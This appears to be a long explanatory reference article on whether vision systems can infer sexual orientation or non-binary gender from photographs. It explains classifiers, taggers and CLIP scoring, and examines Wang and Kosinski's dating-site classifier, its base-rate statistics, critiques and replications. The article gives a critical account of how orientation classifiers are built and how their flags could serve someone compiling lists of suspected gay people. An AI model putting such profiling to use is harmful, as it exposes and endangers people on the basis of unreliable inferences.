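# Whether vision systems infer sexual orientation and non-binary gender from photographs, and what their labels show about their categories

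## What a photograph can show, and how a system comes to output a label

Automatic gender recognition software assigns a gender to a person in a picture, usually from the face and usually with only two options. Most commercial face analysis services include it, and it is used in advertising, security and healthcare products. A smaller and more disputed body of research has trained software to guess from a portrait whether someone is gay or straight. Photo services and chatbots also apply words to people, though more loosely, when they tag or describe pictures. The question in each case is whether the word follows from anything in the photograph and, if not, how the system came to produce it.

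Classifiers can sort some sets of photographs into "gay" and "straight" more accurately than guessing would. The best-known example is Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski's experiment on dating-site portraits. Two sets of portraits can differ in grooming, camera angle or lighting, and a classifier will use whatever differs, so its accuracy doesn't mean that a face reveals sexual orientation. *How Computers See Gender*, an audit by Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, found that the gender classifiers companies were selling in 2019 could not return "non-binary" for anyone. A system with only two labels returns one of them whatever the face looks like, so its output doesn't mean that a face reveals gender identity either.

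### Orientation, identity, expression and perceived gender

*Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation*, a 2022 National Academies report for the US National Institutes of Health, divides sexual orientation into attraction, behaviour and identity (a person's own sense of their sexuality), which may not match. A woman may be attracted to women and men, call herself straight, and have had only boyfriends. Studies of photographs nearly always reduce this to gay or straight and take each person's label from a dating profile.

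Gender identity is a person's own sense of being a man, a woman, both, neither or something else. Someone whose gender identity is not simply man or woman is non-binary. Gender expression is how a person presents, through hair, clothes, make-up and manner. Perceived gender is the gender that an onlooker assigns from appearance, so it depends on the onlooker as well as the person pictured. *VisoGender* (2023), a dataset for testing how image-text models handle pronouns, was built without contact with the people pictured. It therefore records only the gender that an outside annotator inferred, and acknowledges that the person might disagree.

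A photograph shows expression directly, but only for one moment, which may have been a costume party or a job interview. It is evidence of identity only through expression, and the link between the two is loose. Quaresmini and Zanotti (2025), in *Fairness through Feedback*, give the example of visible make-up, which most men in many Western cultures do not regularly wear. Most people follow such expectations, but some do not, and an onlooker cannot tell from the picture alone whether the person in it does. The link is looser still for non-binary people, because there is no agreed way to look non-binary. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, put perceived-gender labels on nearly 200 million figures in a huge collection of web images. They left out a non-binary label, partly because they judged visual cues inadequate for it, and they concede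 that the omission adds to the erasure of non-binary people from datasets.

Sexual orientation has no equivalent of gender expression that a portrait reliably shows. A photograph may instead contain context, such as a partner, a rainbow flag or a wedding. In a pilot for *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), image-editing models asked to make a face look gay or straight sometimes added a partner or a rainbow pin. Such context is real but limited evidence. A picture of two brides suggests that two women married each other, unless it is an advertisement, but it doesn't show whether either of them is bisexual. Without context, a photograph often contains nothing that bears on orientation. Researchers dispute whether facial features carry some statistical trace of it. Even if they do, a trace across thousands of portraits would not establish the orientation of any one person.

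### One photograph, four kinds of system

A hypothetical photograph shows one person with short hair and a dark suit against a grey wall. The person is non-binary and bisexual, but nobody could know that from the picture.

The simplest system for labelling a photograph is a trained classifier with fixed classes. Quaresmini and Zanotti describe the usual steps for classifying gender. The software finds the face and crops the picture to it. It evens out size, alignment and lighting, trims away the neck and background, and reduces what remains to measurements, such as the positions of key points on the face or the texture of the pixels. A classifier trained on labelled faces then turns these measurements into a class. In principle, the earlier steps remove clothing and hair, but Quaresmini and Zanotti note that hairstyle seems to matter even in systems that supposedly analyse only the face.

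The system outputs a label and a score, such as "male, 0.97". The set of words that a system can output is its label vocabulary, which here contains only "male" and "female". "Non-binary" gets no score, not even a low one, because it is not in the vocabulary. A near tie between "male" and "female" means only that the picture resembles both sets of training faces, not that the sitter is non-binary. An orientation classifier works the same way with other labels, typically "gay" and "straight", so it has no correct answer for this sitter either.

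Amazon tells customers of its Rekognition service not to treat the software's gender labels as gender identity. The AWS documentation page *Gender* gives the example of a male actor in a long-haired wig and earrings, whom the software might label female. Pew Research Center, which trained more than 2,000 gender models, likewise acknowledges in *The challenges of using machine learning to identify gender in images* (2019) that its system had no way to account for gender identity apart from physical appearance.

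A classifier can have more than two classes. *Gender Classification and Bias Mitigation in Facial Images* (2020) describes a research classifier with a third, non-binary class. It could have labelled the invented sitter correctly, but only if the sitter resembled the non-binary people in its training photographs. This reliance on appearance is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of gender as an internal identity "not necessarily tied to physical appearances".

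An image tagger, unlike a gender classifier, returns a list of words for what it detects in a picture. Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, distinguish tagging from object recognition, which aims to name every object in view. Tagging aims to name what is salient, which can include actions, facial expressions and social groups. Commercial taggers have thousands of possible words, and their scores suggest that each word has its own detector, so that whether "woman" applies is decided independently of "man". For one picture in Scheuerman and colleagues' tests, of a young woman beside a statue, a company's gender classifier scored "female" only slightly above "male" and returned "female", while the same company's tagger returned both "boy" (0.91) and "girl" (0.904).

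For the person in the suit, a tagger might return "person", "suit" and "businessman". It might also return "man", both "man" and "woman", or no gendered word if none of the detectors for those words scores high enough. It can return only words on its list, which developers can edit. In 2020 Google removed gendered labels from its Cloud Vision tagger, which would return "person" instead, reasoning that appearance does not reveal gender, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*. If a developer adds "homosexual" to the list and trains a detector for it, the tagger will return that word for some photographs.

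Image-text models have no fixed list. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pictures paired with text from the internet, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) sets out how to turn it into a classifier. The user supplies some phrases, typically of the form "A photo of a …". One neural network converts the picture into a list of numbers and another does the same for each phrase. The software then computes the cosine similarity between the picture and each phrase, a measure of how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. A function called softmax turns these similarities into shares that add up to 1. If $s_i$ is the similarity for phrase $i$, that phrase's share is

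$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$, the temperature, sets how much small differences count.

In a made-up example, a photograph has a similarity of 0.24 to "a photo of a straight person" and 0.25 to "a photo of a gay person". With $1/\tau$ at 100, the most that CLIP's designers allowed, the output is 27% straight and 73% gay, so a difference of 0.01 looks like a fairly confident verdict. If a third phrase, "a photo of a person in a suit", is added with a similarity of 0.30, its share is 99% and "gay" falls below 1%, even though the photograph and its similarity to the "gay" phrase are unchanged.

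This is a forced choice, because the system must pick one of the labels supplied even if none fits. Anyone can supply "non-binary" or "bisexual" as a label, and either will score well if the other labels fit worse. Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating CLIP* that any developer can define a class and the model will provide some result. They also measured how much the choice of classes matters. When the labels mixed racial and gender groups with animals and words such as "criminal", CLIP put 29.5% of the pictured 10-to-19-year-olds into a crime or animal class. Adding the label "child" reduced the figure to 14.7%.

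Most people now encounter vision-language models as chatbots. Such a model takes a picture and a question and answers in ordinary text, so it can use almost any word or refuse to answer. Companies train these models to decline certain questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) introduces the term "ungrounded inference" for a conclusion that neither the image nor the user's text justifies, and reports that OpenAI made the model refuse requests for such conclusions about people. Asked whether the person in the suit is gay or straight, a chatbot would probably reply that a photograph cannot show this. Datta and colleagues consistently got that response from a Google model and an OpenAI model, using 150 computer-generated faces. When they showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the refusal rates fell to 92% and 91%. OpenAI's outside testers had noticed a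 similar problem in early versions of GPT-4V, which often produced stereotypes when made to choose among options and then explain the choice.

A model is less likely to refuse a request for a plain description, and its answer may assign a perceived gender in passing. Among the captions that Girrbach and colleagues print from InternVL3, an openly available model, one describes "a woman" with long black hair and a blazer, and another "a person with short dark hair". The invented sitter could be described either way. A model that is free to use any word could also output "non-binary", but it won't necessarily do so. In *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), researchers gave an earlier InternVL model the options "female", "male", "nonbinary" and "unclear" for 5,675,715 figures in AI-generated pictures. The model output "nonbinary" 332 times, about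 once in 17,000. This is not an error rate, because the figures are not real people, but it does show how seldom the model applies the word on looks alone.

### Whether a label is right, and why it is there

Whether the classifier's "male, 0.97" is a mistake depends on the ground truth, the label that a study counts as correct. Scheuerman and colleagues took theirs from hashtags that people had put on their own Instagram portraits. If the sitter had written #nonbinary, both "male" and "female" would be wrong, so the researchers could set the accuracy for that hashtag at 0% without counting anything. But *VisoGender*'s annotators might well have marked the same sitter as masculine, and by that standard "male" would be correct.

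Accuracy figures therefore need careful reading. The gender labeller that Girrbach and colleagues built scored 97.2% in testing, but the test labels came from pictures on which other models had agreed, so the figure measures agreement with those models' output. Girrbach and colleagues themselves warn that this kind of labelling can turn passing human biases into a seemingly objective ground truth. Datta and colleagues had image models edit computer-generated faces to look gay or straight, this time forbidding partners and flags, and then trained classifiers to tell the two sets apart. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time. No real person's orientation was involved, and the correct label for each face was a word in the editing instruction, so the classifiers had learned how image models draw that word.

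A label is right if it matches the ground truth and that ground truth is the thing the label names. Accuracy figures don't explain why the system has that label at all. Katzman and colleagues observe that binary gender classification relies on the beliefs that visual appearance can determine gender and that there are only two gender identities. Even a classifier that agreed with every annotator about every face would rely on both beliefs. To find out how "male" and "female" came to be the only labels, one has to examine the list of labels, the training pictures, and whatever the builders wrote or will say about their choices.

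By itself, the absence of a label is weak evidence of a developer's motive. Girrbach and colleagues left out "non-binary" after explaining why they thought pictures could not support it. Google removed "man" and "woman" for similar reasons. A developer who reused a dataset with two gender columns may never have considered the question. In all three cases, the person in the suit is not labelled "non-binary".

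## Experiments that trained software to guess sexual orientation from faces

Since the early 2000s psychologists have tested "gaydar", the supposed ability to tell from someone's looks whether they are gay. In a 2012 experiment by Tabak and Zayas, 24 students judged photographs of 400 faces, half of them of gay people. They got 60% right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement* (Gelman, Mattson and Simpson, 2018) describes Wang and Kosinski's experiment as a similar exercise with an algorithm in place of the students.

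Wang and Kosinski, both then at Stanford University, published their paper in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology* in 2018, under a title that begins "Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans". Newspapers had covered a preprint in September 2017, so much of the public argument took place before the final paper appeared.

### The photographs and their labels

The pictures came from public profiles on an American dating site. Wang and Kosinski inferred each user's orientation from the gender of the partners they were looking for, so a man seeking men counted as gay and a man seeking women as straight. Bisexual people had no category. In *Author Note*, a defence of the paper last updated in 2022, Kosinski and Wang concede that some users in either group may have been bisexual, and argue that correcting such errors would probably raise the accuracy. That is plausible if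 correcting them means removing those users from the sample, but photographs outside an experiment would still include bisexual people.

The researchers kept only pictures that showed a single face, large and clear enough to analyse. They limited the sample to users between 18 and 40, and to white users because the site had too few users of other ethnicities. This left 35,326 pictures of 14,776 people, split evenly between men and women and between gay and straight people, according to KQED's *Study Claiming AI Can Detect Sexual Orientation Cleared for Publication*. The researchers chose the even split, which does not reflect the proportion of people who are gay.

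*The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, a 2024 critique, quotes Wang and Kosinski's argument that self-taken pictures make the results more true to life than laboratory portraits would. But people choose dating portraits to attract a particular kind of partner. The gay men in this sample chose pictures for men to look at and the straight men chose them for women, so the two sets of photographs would differ wherever the two audiences' tastes differ, or wherever users think they do.

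### From a face to a score

Wang and Kosinski used an existing neural network, VGG-Face, rather than training one from scratch. VGG-Face is designed to recognise the same person in different pictures, and it turns a face into a list of 4,096 numbers that have no plain meaning. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* (2023), which used a network of the same type, explains that a single number may mix features that people think of as separate, such as skin tone, facial width and eye colour.

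The researchers compressed the 4,096 numbers to 500 and entered them into a logistic regression, one for men and one for women. A logistic regression multiplies each number $x_k$ by a weight $b_k$, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a value between 0 and 1:

$$P(\text{gay}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1 x_1 + \dots + b_{500} x_{500})}}$$

Fitting the model means finding the weights that best separate the gay users from the straight ones. Wang and Kosinski used a method called LASSO, which sets the weights of unhelpful numbers to zero.

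A model that uses 500 numbers can fit accidents of the sample, so the researchers used cross-validation. They divided the users into 20 groups, fitted the model on 19 of them and scored the people in the twentieth, then repeated this until every user had a score from a model fitted without that user's data. This guards against memorising individuals, but it does not stop the model from relying on a habit that gay users of the site share, such as a style of selfie, because that habit is present in all 20 groups.

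Kosinski and Wang address this worry mainly through their choice of network. They argue that software that must recognise a person at different ages and in different lighting has to rely on fixed features, which lowers the risk that the classifier picks up something superficial. They also cropped away the background. Both steps help, but neither rules out grooming as a cue. A man who always wears a beard has it in every picture, so using the beard would help a network recognise him.

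### The results, and the human comparison

The software reached 81% for men and 71% for women with one photograph per person, and 91% and 83% with five.

For comparison, human judges recruited online looked at pairs of faces from the same collection, one of a gay person and one of a straight person, and chose the one they thought more likely to be gay. They were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women. Kosinski and Wang use this result to support the claim in their title that software does better than people. They also use it as evidence that dating portraits aren't unusually revealing, since the judges did no better than people in earlier studies had done with standardised laboratory photographs.

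The second use is weaker than the first. A classifier can use a small, consistent difference in brightness or camera position that no person would notice, so the judges' poor scores don't show that the pictures lacked such differences. Unlike the judges, the software had also learned from thousands of labelled portraits from the same site.

Wang and Kosinski also tested the classifier on gay men from Facebook. Gelman and colleagues describe this sample as around 900 white men who said they were looking for a male partner and had liked at least two pages of the type "Gay and fabulous". Wang and Kosinski had no equally good way to identify straight men on Facebook, so they used the straight men from the dating site for comparison. The classifier ranked the gay man higher in 74% of pairs. It could barely distinguish the gay Facebook users from the gay dating-site users, which is some evidence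 that it was not just detecting which website a picture came from. This is the paper's best support for the claim that the result extends beyond one site. However, all the straight men still came from the dating site, and the gay men had advertised their orientation.

### What "81%" measures

The software's percentages are AUC values. AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. An AUC of 81% means that if one gay man and one straight man are drawn at random from the sample, the gay man will have the higher score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

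Choosing which of two men is gay is easier than labelling a single photograph, because exactly one of the two is known to be gay. To label a single photograph, someone has to choose a threshold, a score above which the software outputs "gay". The number of mistakes then depends on that threshold and on the base rate, the share of the population that is gay.

The following worked example is this reference's own calculation, not one from the paper. Assume that the scores of gay men and of straight men each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread, and that the two averages lie $d$ standard deviations apart. Then

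$$\text{AUC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{share correct in each group} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the second formula applies to the balanced threshold, halfway between the two averages. An AUC of 81% corresponds to a $d$ of about 1.24, which gives about 73% correct in each group.

In a group of 1,000 men of whom 50 are gay, the software would correctly flag about 73% of the gay men (37) as gay and wrongly flag about 27% of the 950 straight men (254). About one in eight of the 291 men flagged would be gay, and 13 gay men would go unflagged.

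Wang and Kosinski ran a simulation of their own, which gives a more favourable picture. It has 1,000 men of whom 70 are gay, and it uses the classifier with five photographs per man and an AUC of 91%. Instead of a balanced threshold, they took the men with the highest scores:

| Men selected | Gay men among them | Share of selection who are gay | Expected from a random draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 | 47 | 47% | 7 |
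| Top 30 | 23 | 77% | 2.1 |
| Top 10 | 9 | 90% | 0.7 |

The two results are compatible. The simulation uses more gay men, five photographs of each man instead of one, and a much stricter threshold. The normal-distribution formulas above predict 44 gay men in the simulation's top 100, close to the 47 Wang and Kosinski report, so assuming normal distributions seems reasonable. With one photograph per man, they predict about 30.

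A stricter threshold makes each guess more likely to be right but misses more gay men. The top 10 contains 9 gay men, but the other 61 are among the remaining 990. Even the top 100 leaves out 23 of the 70. The BBC's *Row over AI that 'identifies gay faces'* (2017) reported this as a sign that the software did worse outside the pair test, but it would be fairer to say that an AUC of 91% gives this result when few people belong to the group.

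Gelman and colleagues make the base-rate point with a hypothetical classifier that gets 90% of gay people and 90% of straight people right. If 4% of the population is gay, only 27% of the people it flags are gay:

$$\frac{0.04 \times 0.9}{0.04 \times 0.9 + 0.96 \times 0.1} = 0.27$$

That classifier would have an AUC of about 96.5% on the normal assumption, far better than Wang and Kosinski's. Gelman and colleagues also calculate that even software that caught every gay person would have to get about 96% of straight people right before half its flags were correct. They add that nothing in Wang and Kosinski's results suggests that more than half of the people flagged in the general population would be gay. This is right for a threshold that flags hundreds of people in a thousand, but not, at least on paper, for the top 30 in the simulation. The simulated men, though, came from the dating site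 and so had the same kind of portraits as the men in the training data.

Both sides of the public dispute misinterpreted the 81% figure. In their press release, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign, two American LGBTQ organisations, took it to mean that the software could call nearly 20% of straight men gay. Wang and Kosinski replied that this was what they had reported. But an AUC of 81% doesn't fix the error rate for straight men at 19%. That rate varies with the threshold, and at the balanced threshold it is nearer 27%. The *Author Note* makes a similar mistake when it compares the 91% with the share of men whom someone could label correctly by calling everybody straight (93%), because these are different measures. It is right, however, that overall accuracy is a poor guide when one group is small. A classifier can be useful for picking out likely members of a rare group even if its overall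 accuracy is no better than that of a rule that ignores the photographs.

In the worked example, only one flag in eight is correct, which is far too unreliable for judging any one man. But that is still two and a half times the base rate. The result is worrying because this makes the flags useful to someone drawing up a list of suspects, who might not care that the other seven are wrong.

### The prenatal hormone explanation

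To find out what the classifier was using, Wang and Kosinski averaged the faces it had scored as most and least likely to be gay and compared the composites. The "gay" male composite had a narrower jaw, a longer nose, a larger forehead and less facial hair than the "straight" one. The "lesbian" composite had a larger jaw, a smaller forehead, less eye make-up, darker hair and a higher neckline than the "straight" female one. Lesbians also smiled less in their pictures. A shadow on some of the composite foreheads came from baseball caps, which straight men and lesbians wore more often.

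The researchers summed up these differences by calling gay men's and lesbians' faces "gender atypical". To measure this, they trained a second classifier to tell men from women and used its estimate of how likely a face was to be female as a femininity score. *The reanimation of pseudoscience* singles out this step. By this measure, gay men's faces were on average more feminine than straight men's, and lesbians' faces were more masculine than straight women's. The differences were small, and Kosinski and Wang stress that they are averages and that the population includes many very masculine gay men and very feminine lesbians.

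They offered the prenatal hormone theory as an explanation. Androgens, the hormones that direct male development, affect the face and the brain before birth. According to the theory, a male fetus with unusually low exposure to them is more likely to become a gay man, and a female fetus with unusually high exposure is more likely to become a lesbian. If the theory is right and the same hormones shape the jaw and forehead, gay people's faces should be slightly atypical for their gender, as the composites seemed to be.

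The researchers made stronger claims about the theory in their paper than in their *Author Note*. KQED quotes the paper as saying that the results "provide strong support" for the theory, and Gelman and colleagues quote its aim to "advance our understanding of the origins of sexual orientation". The *Author Note* says that the study was neither designed nor intended to explore the theory or those origins, and that agreement between the results and the theory doesn't prove the theory. Instead, it presents this agreement as perhaps the most important reason to believe that the classifier was responding to faces and not to something incidental.

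The classifier's findings can't support the hormone theory while also relying on it for credibility. A classifier that fits the theory gains some credibility if the theory is already secure, but if the theory needs the classifier's support, the findings must be established without it. The fit is also loose, because baseball caps, necklines and eye make-up count as gender atypical too, and nobody thinks that hormones produce them directly.

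The best evidence for a difference in the face itself is a test in which the researchers removed everything but the facial outline. Accuracy fell but stayed above 70% for men and 60% for women. An outline has no make-up or hairstyle, but it does change with head tilt and camera position. Later work on make-up, glasses and camera angle bears on how much of the signal remains after accounting for them. Benedict Jones, who ran the Face Research Lab at the University of Glasgow, objected more generally, telling the BBC in 2017 that gay and straight people might be choosing to portray themselves in systematically different ways, with no difference in their faces.

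Gelman and colleagues object more specifically to Wang and Kosinski's speculation. Wang and Kosinski suggest that brighter faces among gay men could point to lower testosterone, but gay men might equally be more likely to filter their dating pictures. They also ask whether gay men wear fewer beards because of fashion or because they grow less facial hair. The data can't show which explanations are right, since the pictures contain no information about hormones, before birth or after. Gelman and colleagues suspect that most noticeable differences come from choices that gay people make, often as signals to one another, and that the contrast between "nature" and "nurture" leaves this possibility out.

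### A warning, and how people received it

Kosinski and Wang present the study as a privacy warning. By their account, it began by accident when they were searching the backgrounds of volunteers' profile pictures for clues to personality and noticed that they seemed able to read something from the faces. They then tried face-recognition software, which did better than they could. They say that the results disturbed them and that they spent a long time deciding whether to publish.

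Kosinski and Wang write that they decided to publish because companies and governments already had such tools and the public didn't know it. In *A Word from the Coauthor about a Recent Peer-Reviewed Study*, Kosinski (2017) wrote, "We exposed an existing risk, but played no part in creating it." The *Author Note* cites as a precedent Kosinski's 2013 finding that software could predict intimate traits from the pages people liked on Facebook. Within weeks, Facebook stopped making likes public by default. Kosinski and Wang are less hopeful about faces, which people can't easily hide, and conclude that gay people's safety will depend more on tolerance and human rights than on privacy.

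GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign responded on 8 September 2017 with a joint press release, which *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study* (Towle, 2017) reprints at length. Jim Halloran of GLAAD denied that technology can identify anyone's sexual orientation. Halloran said the software had found a pattern among some openly gay white people on dating sites, and called the research "a description of beauty standards on dating sites". The research left out people of colour, transgender people, older people and anyone who doesn't post dating photographs. Ashland Johnson of the Human Rights Campaign called the study "junk science" and asked what would happen if a brutal regime used it to find people it believed to be gay.

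Wang and Kosinski accused the organisations of "premature judgement" and said that only data and replication could debunk a scientific finding. They were right to dispute the release's claim that the study had not been peer reviewed, because the journal had already reviewed and accepted it. They agreed that the sample was all white, but said the study still showed that software could distinguish gay from straight among white people, and they expected the same to hold for others.

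Their weakest reply was that the release contradicted itself, because a technology that cannot identify gay people would be useless to a regime that wanted to find them. A police force that believes in a useless test can still arrest people because of its results, and Halloran had made this point by mentioning heterosexuals whom the software might wrongly out.

The sociologist Greggor Mattson, who later wrote the *Gaydar* paper with Gelman and Simpson, accused the researchers of "stunning tone-deafness" about the ethics. Alex Bollinger, on the site LGBTQ Nation, called the press release silly and recommended curiosity about what further studies would find. KQED reported that the American Psychological Association, which publishes the journal, paused to check the paperwork behind the university's ethical approval, but not the findings, and cleared the paper within days.

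The privacy warning doesn't depend on the hormone theory. Kosinski and Wang point out that a classifier using only grooming and fashion could still expose people, many of whom make those choices without thinking. But the warning assumes that the software works on people who hide their orientation. Gelman and colleagues note that the gay people in this sample had identified themselves as gay on a dating site and wanted others to know. A closeted man may avoid the haircut, pose or filter the classifier relied on. The study didn't test such men, and it is hard to see how any study could do so ethically.

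### A disputed reanalysis and later classifiers

Wang and Kosinski posted anonymised data and code, and *A Replication Study* (Leuner, 2019) repeated their approach on a new set of 20,910 photographs. A more damaging claim appeared in 2024, when the statistician Andrew Gelman published a document from an anonymous psychologist and a collaborator, and summarised two complaints in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*.

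The first criticism concerns which users ended up in the final sample. The paper describes removing some users at random to balance ages and group sizes. The critics shuffled the posted data five million times, applied the same steps after each shuffle, and always obtained between 3,994 and 4,110 gay men and between 3,760 and 3,846 lesbians. The paper reports 3,947 gay men and 3,441 lesbians, both below those ranges. The critics conclude that someone must have ordered the data by hand. Gelman is not convinced that this is the only explanation, but agrees that the dataset does not seem to have been assembled quite as the paper describes.

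The second complaint would be much more serious if it held up. The critics shuffled a later version of the data once more, refitted the model and got AUC values below 57%, hardly better than guessing. Gelman did not run the code. Wang and Kosinski had added noise to the posted files and reordered the face measurements to protect anonymity, and had warned that results might differ minimally. A fall from 81% to 57% is more than minimal, but it is roughly what would happen if the shuffle had separated the face measurements from their labels, so someone willing to be named should check the figure. Leuner used new photographs, so a fault in Wang and Kosinski's files could not by itself explain both studies' results.

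Hardly anyone seems to have trained a new classifier of this kind since 2023. That year, Dazed covered researchers who tried to separate gay from straight men with deep learning, but they used recordings of electrical activity in the brain rather than faces. *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation* tested political views instead, and improved on the dating-site design by using standardised pictures of neutral expressions and controlling for demographics and self-presentation. Applying the same design to sexual orientation would be more informative than using another collection of dating portraits, because the people photographed would not choose their own pictures.

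Datta and colleagues trained the one recent gay-or-straight image classifier on their edited, computer-generated faces. They started with 1,002 faces and requested a "gay" and a "straight" version of each, so the underlying faces in the two sets were largely the same. Their classifiers separated "gay" from "straight" faces with 83% to 88% accuracy, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 53% when the task was to separate two random halves of the "gay" set or two random halves of the "straight" set. The higher accuracy therefore came from the edits. The finding held in further tests that controlled for zoom, background and facial expression.

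These figures are percentages of pictures labelled correctly in a balanced test, not AUC values. The comparable figure for Wang and Kosinski's software, with one photograph per man, is the 73% in the worked example. Datta and colleagues' classifiers were therefore more accurate at telling two stereotypes apart than Wang and Kosinski's software was with two groups of men.

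## Tests of which cues those classifiers use

Wang and Kosinski's software could be relying on bone structure, grooming or the height of the camera, and its accuracy alone doesn't show which. When a researcher collects gay and straight people's pictures from different websites, software can also score well just by detecting which website a picture came from. Most tests of these explanations remove something from the portraits or the sample and measure how much accuracy remains.

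### Make-up, glasses and beards

*Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?* (2018), by the Google researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Margaret Mitchell and the Princeton psychologist Alexander Todorov, starts from Wang and Kosinski's composite faces. The composites differ in eye make-up, and glasses appear on the gay man and faintly on the lesbian, but not on the straight composites. *Machine learning about sexual orientation?* (2017), a case study for Calling Bullshit, a course on quantitative reasoning, points out that the composites exaggerate differences because each one averages only the 100 faces that the classifier scored as most or least likely to be gay.

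To find out whether the habits were real, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues surveyed 8,000 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They asked 77 yes-or-no questions, such as "Do you have a beard?", along with questions about gender and orientation. Lesbians used eyeshadow much less than straight women did. Gay men and lesbians wore glasses more than their straight counterparts. Eyesight doesn't seem to be the reason, at least among women, since those under 40 reported vision defects at roughly the same rate whatever their orientation, but those attracted only to men wore contact lenses more.

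In the survey, men attracted only to women were 35% more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache, and 75% more likely among those under 31. But men in their forties had about as much facial hair whichever gender they were attracted to. Wang and Kosinski had suggested that low exposure to male hormones before birth might give gay men sparser beards, but such an effect probably wouldn't disappear at 40. A fashion among younger men fits the survey results better. Wang and Kosinski had also linked the darker skin of the straight male composite to testosterone, but straight men in the survey were 29% more likely to work outdoors, which could also explain darker skin.

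The researchers then gave these answers the same test as the software: given one straight woman and one lesbian, choose the lesbian. If only one of the two wears eyeshadow, guess that she is straight, and otherwise flip a coin. This rule was right 63% of the time. For any yes-or-no habit, the expected success rate is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{2}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of each group with the habit, so 63% implies a gap of about 26 percentage points. Six more questions, about make-up, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking one's looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised the figure to 70%. Wang and Kosinski's software had reached 71% for women from one photograph.

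Height, which nobody chooses, was nearly useless by comparison. Lesbians were about four times as likely as straight women to be over six feet tall (2% against 0.5%). But in a pair of one lesbian and one straight woman, guessing that the taller one was the lesbian was right 51% of the time.

The survey shows that guesses based on a few habits could match the software's score for women, but not that the software used those habits. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give no equivalent figure for men, for whom the software scored ten points higher.

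### The height of the camera

Wang and Kosinski's classifier still beat chance when it had only the outline of the face. Make-up cannot explain this result, but Agüera y Arcas and colleagues suggest that camera angle can. A camera held slightly below the face makes the chin look larger, the nose shorter and the forehead smaller, features that Wang and Kosinski called masculine. If straight men tend to photograph themselves from below, straight women from above, and gay men and lesbians from directly in front, then gay people's faces will look "gender atypical" even if their bones are no different. In the composites, the nostrils are more visible on the straight man than on the gay man, and more visible on the lesbian than on the straight woman, which fits this account.

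Kosinski and Wang relied on VGG-Face to ignore changes in pose and expression. Tests by Tom White of Victoria University in New Zealand, which Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite, show that the network's output retains a good deal of information about both. A classifier given only that output told happy from neutral expressions 92% of the time. Another picked out the heads facing right in a set of 576 pictures without a mistake.

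This makes the camera a possible explanation, but the essay has no measurements of how gay and straight people hold one. Leuner used software to estimate the angle of each head in the new dating-site photographs, and reports no strong correlation between any angle and orientation. The correlation for pitch, which changes with camera height, was 0.10 among women and 0.03 among men. The correlation for sideways tilt was 0.05 among women and 0.16 among men.

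Leuner sometimes shortens this to "not correlated", which is an overstatement. If the angles follow normal distributions, a correlation of 0.16 makes it possible to pick the gay man out of a pair about 59% of the time. For women, a correlation of 0.10 gives about 56%. As predicted, straight women and gay men favoured slightly higher camera positions than lesbians and straight men. Leuner had already excluded pictures with a pitch above 10 degrees, where the effect might have been larger. Still, camera height looks like a minor cue in this dataset, especially for men.

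### A replication with photographs from three websites

Leuner, in a master's dissertation at the University of Pretoria, rebuilt two of Wang and Kosinski's models and added a third. The first uses VGG-Face. The second uses only the distances between 83 points that software places on the eyes, eyebrows, nose, mouth and outline of the face. The third uses a portrait blurred to a five-by-five grid of coloured squares. The people photographed were 18 to 35 and came from many countries, though most were white or Asian. Leuner left out anyone who expressed interest in more than one gender.

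| Model | Men, one photograph | Women, one photograph | Men, three photographs | Women, three photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-Face | 68% | 77% | 78% | 88% |
| Distances between facial points | 62% | 72% | 68% | 81% |
| Five-by-five blur | 63% | 72% | 63% | 82% |

These are AUC values, like Wang and Kosinski's. Leuner calls the accuracy "broadly similar" to theirs, and overall it is, but their software did better on men and Leuner's did better on women. Leuner suggests that the women may have been easier to classify because the new sample included some straight transgender women, but did not test this.

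The most predictive parts of the face also differed between the two studies. In Wang and Kosinski's study, the facial contour predicted orientation as well as any other feature or better, and they relied on this result because a jawline is hard to alter. In Leuner's data, the eyes were most predictive for women, and the eyes and eyebrows for men. The contour ranked at or near the bottom, and men's noses had no predictive value. If a biological difference shapes the jaw, the contour should be predictive in both studies, unless that difference varies a great deal between populations.

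The larger problem is that the gay and straight users' pictures came mostly from different sites. Leuner's first site had too few gay users, so Leuner added one site for gay men and another for gay women. Every straight user came from the first site, while about nine in ten of the gay users' pictures that Leuner downloaded came from the other two. Differences between the sites in image compression, upload rules or clientele would therefore look like differences in orientation. Leuner mentions compression as a possible cue, but the dissertation doesn't report training and testing on the first site alone, which would have checked for this. The roughly 17,000 gay users' photographs from that site might have been enough to try. The age profiles also differed, with gay women peaking at around 20 and straight women at around 25.

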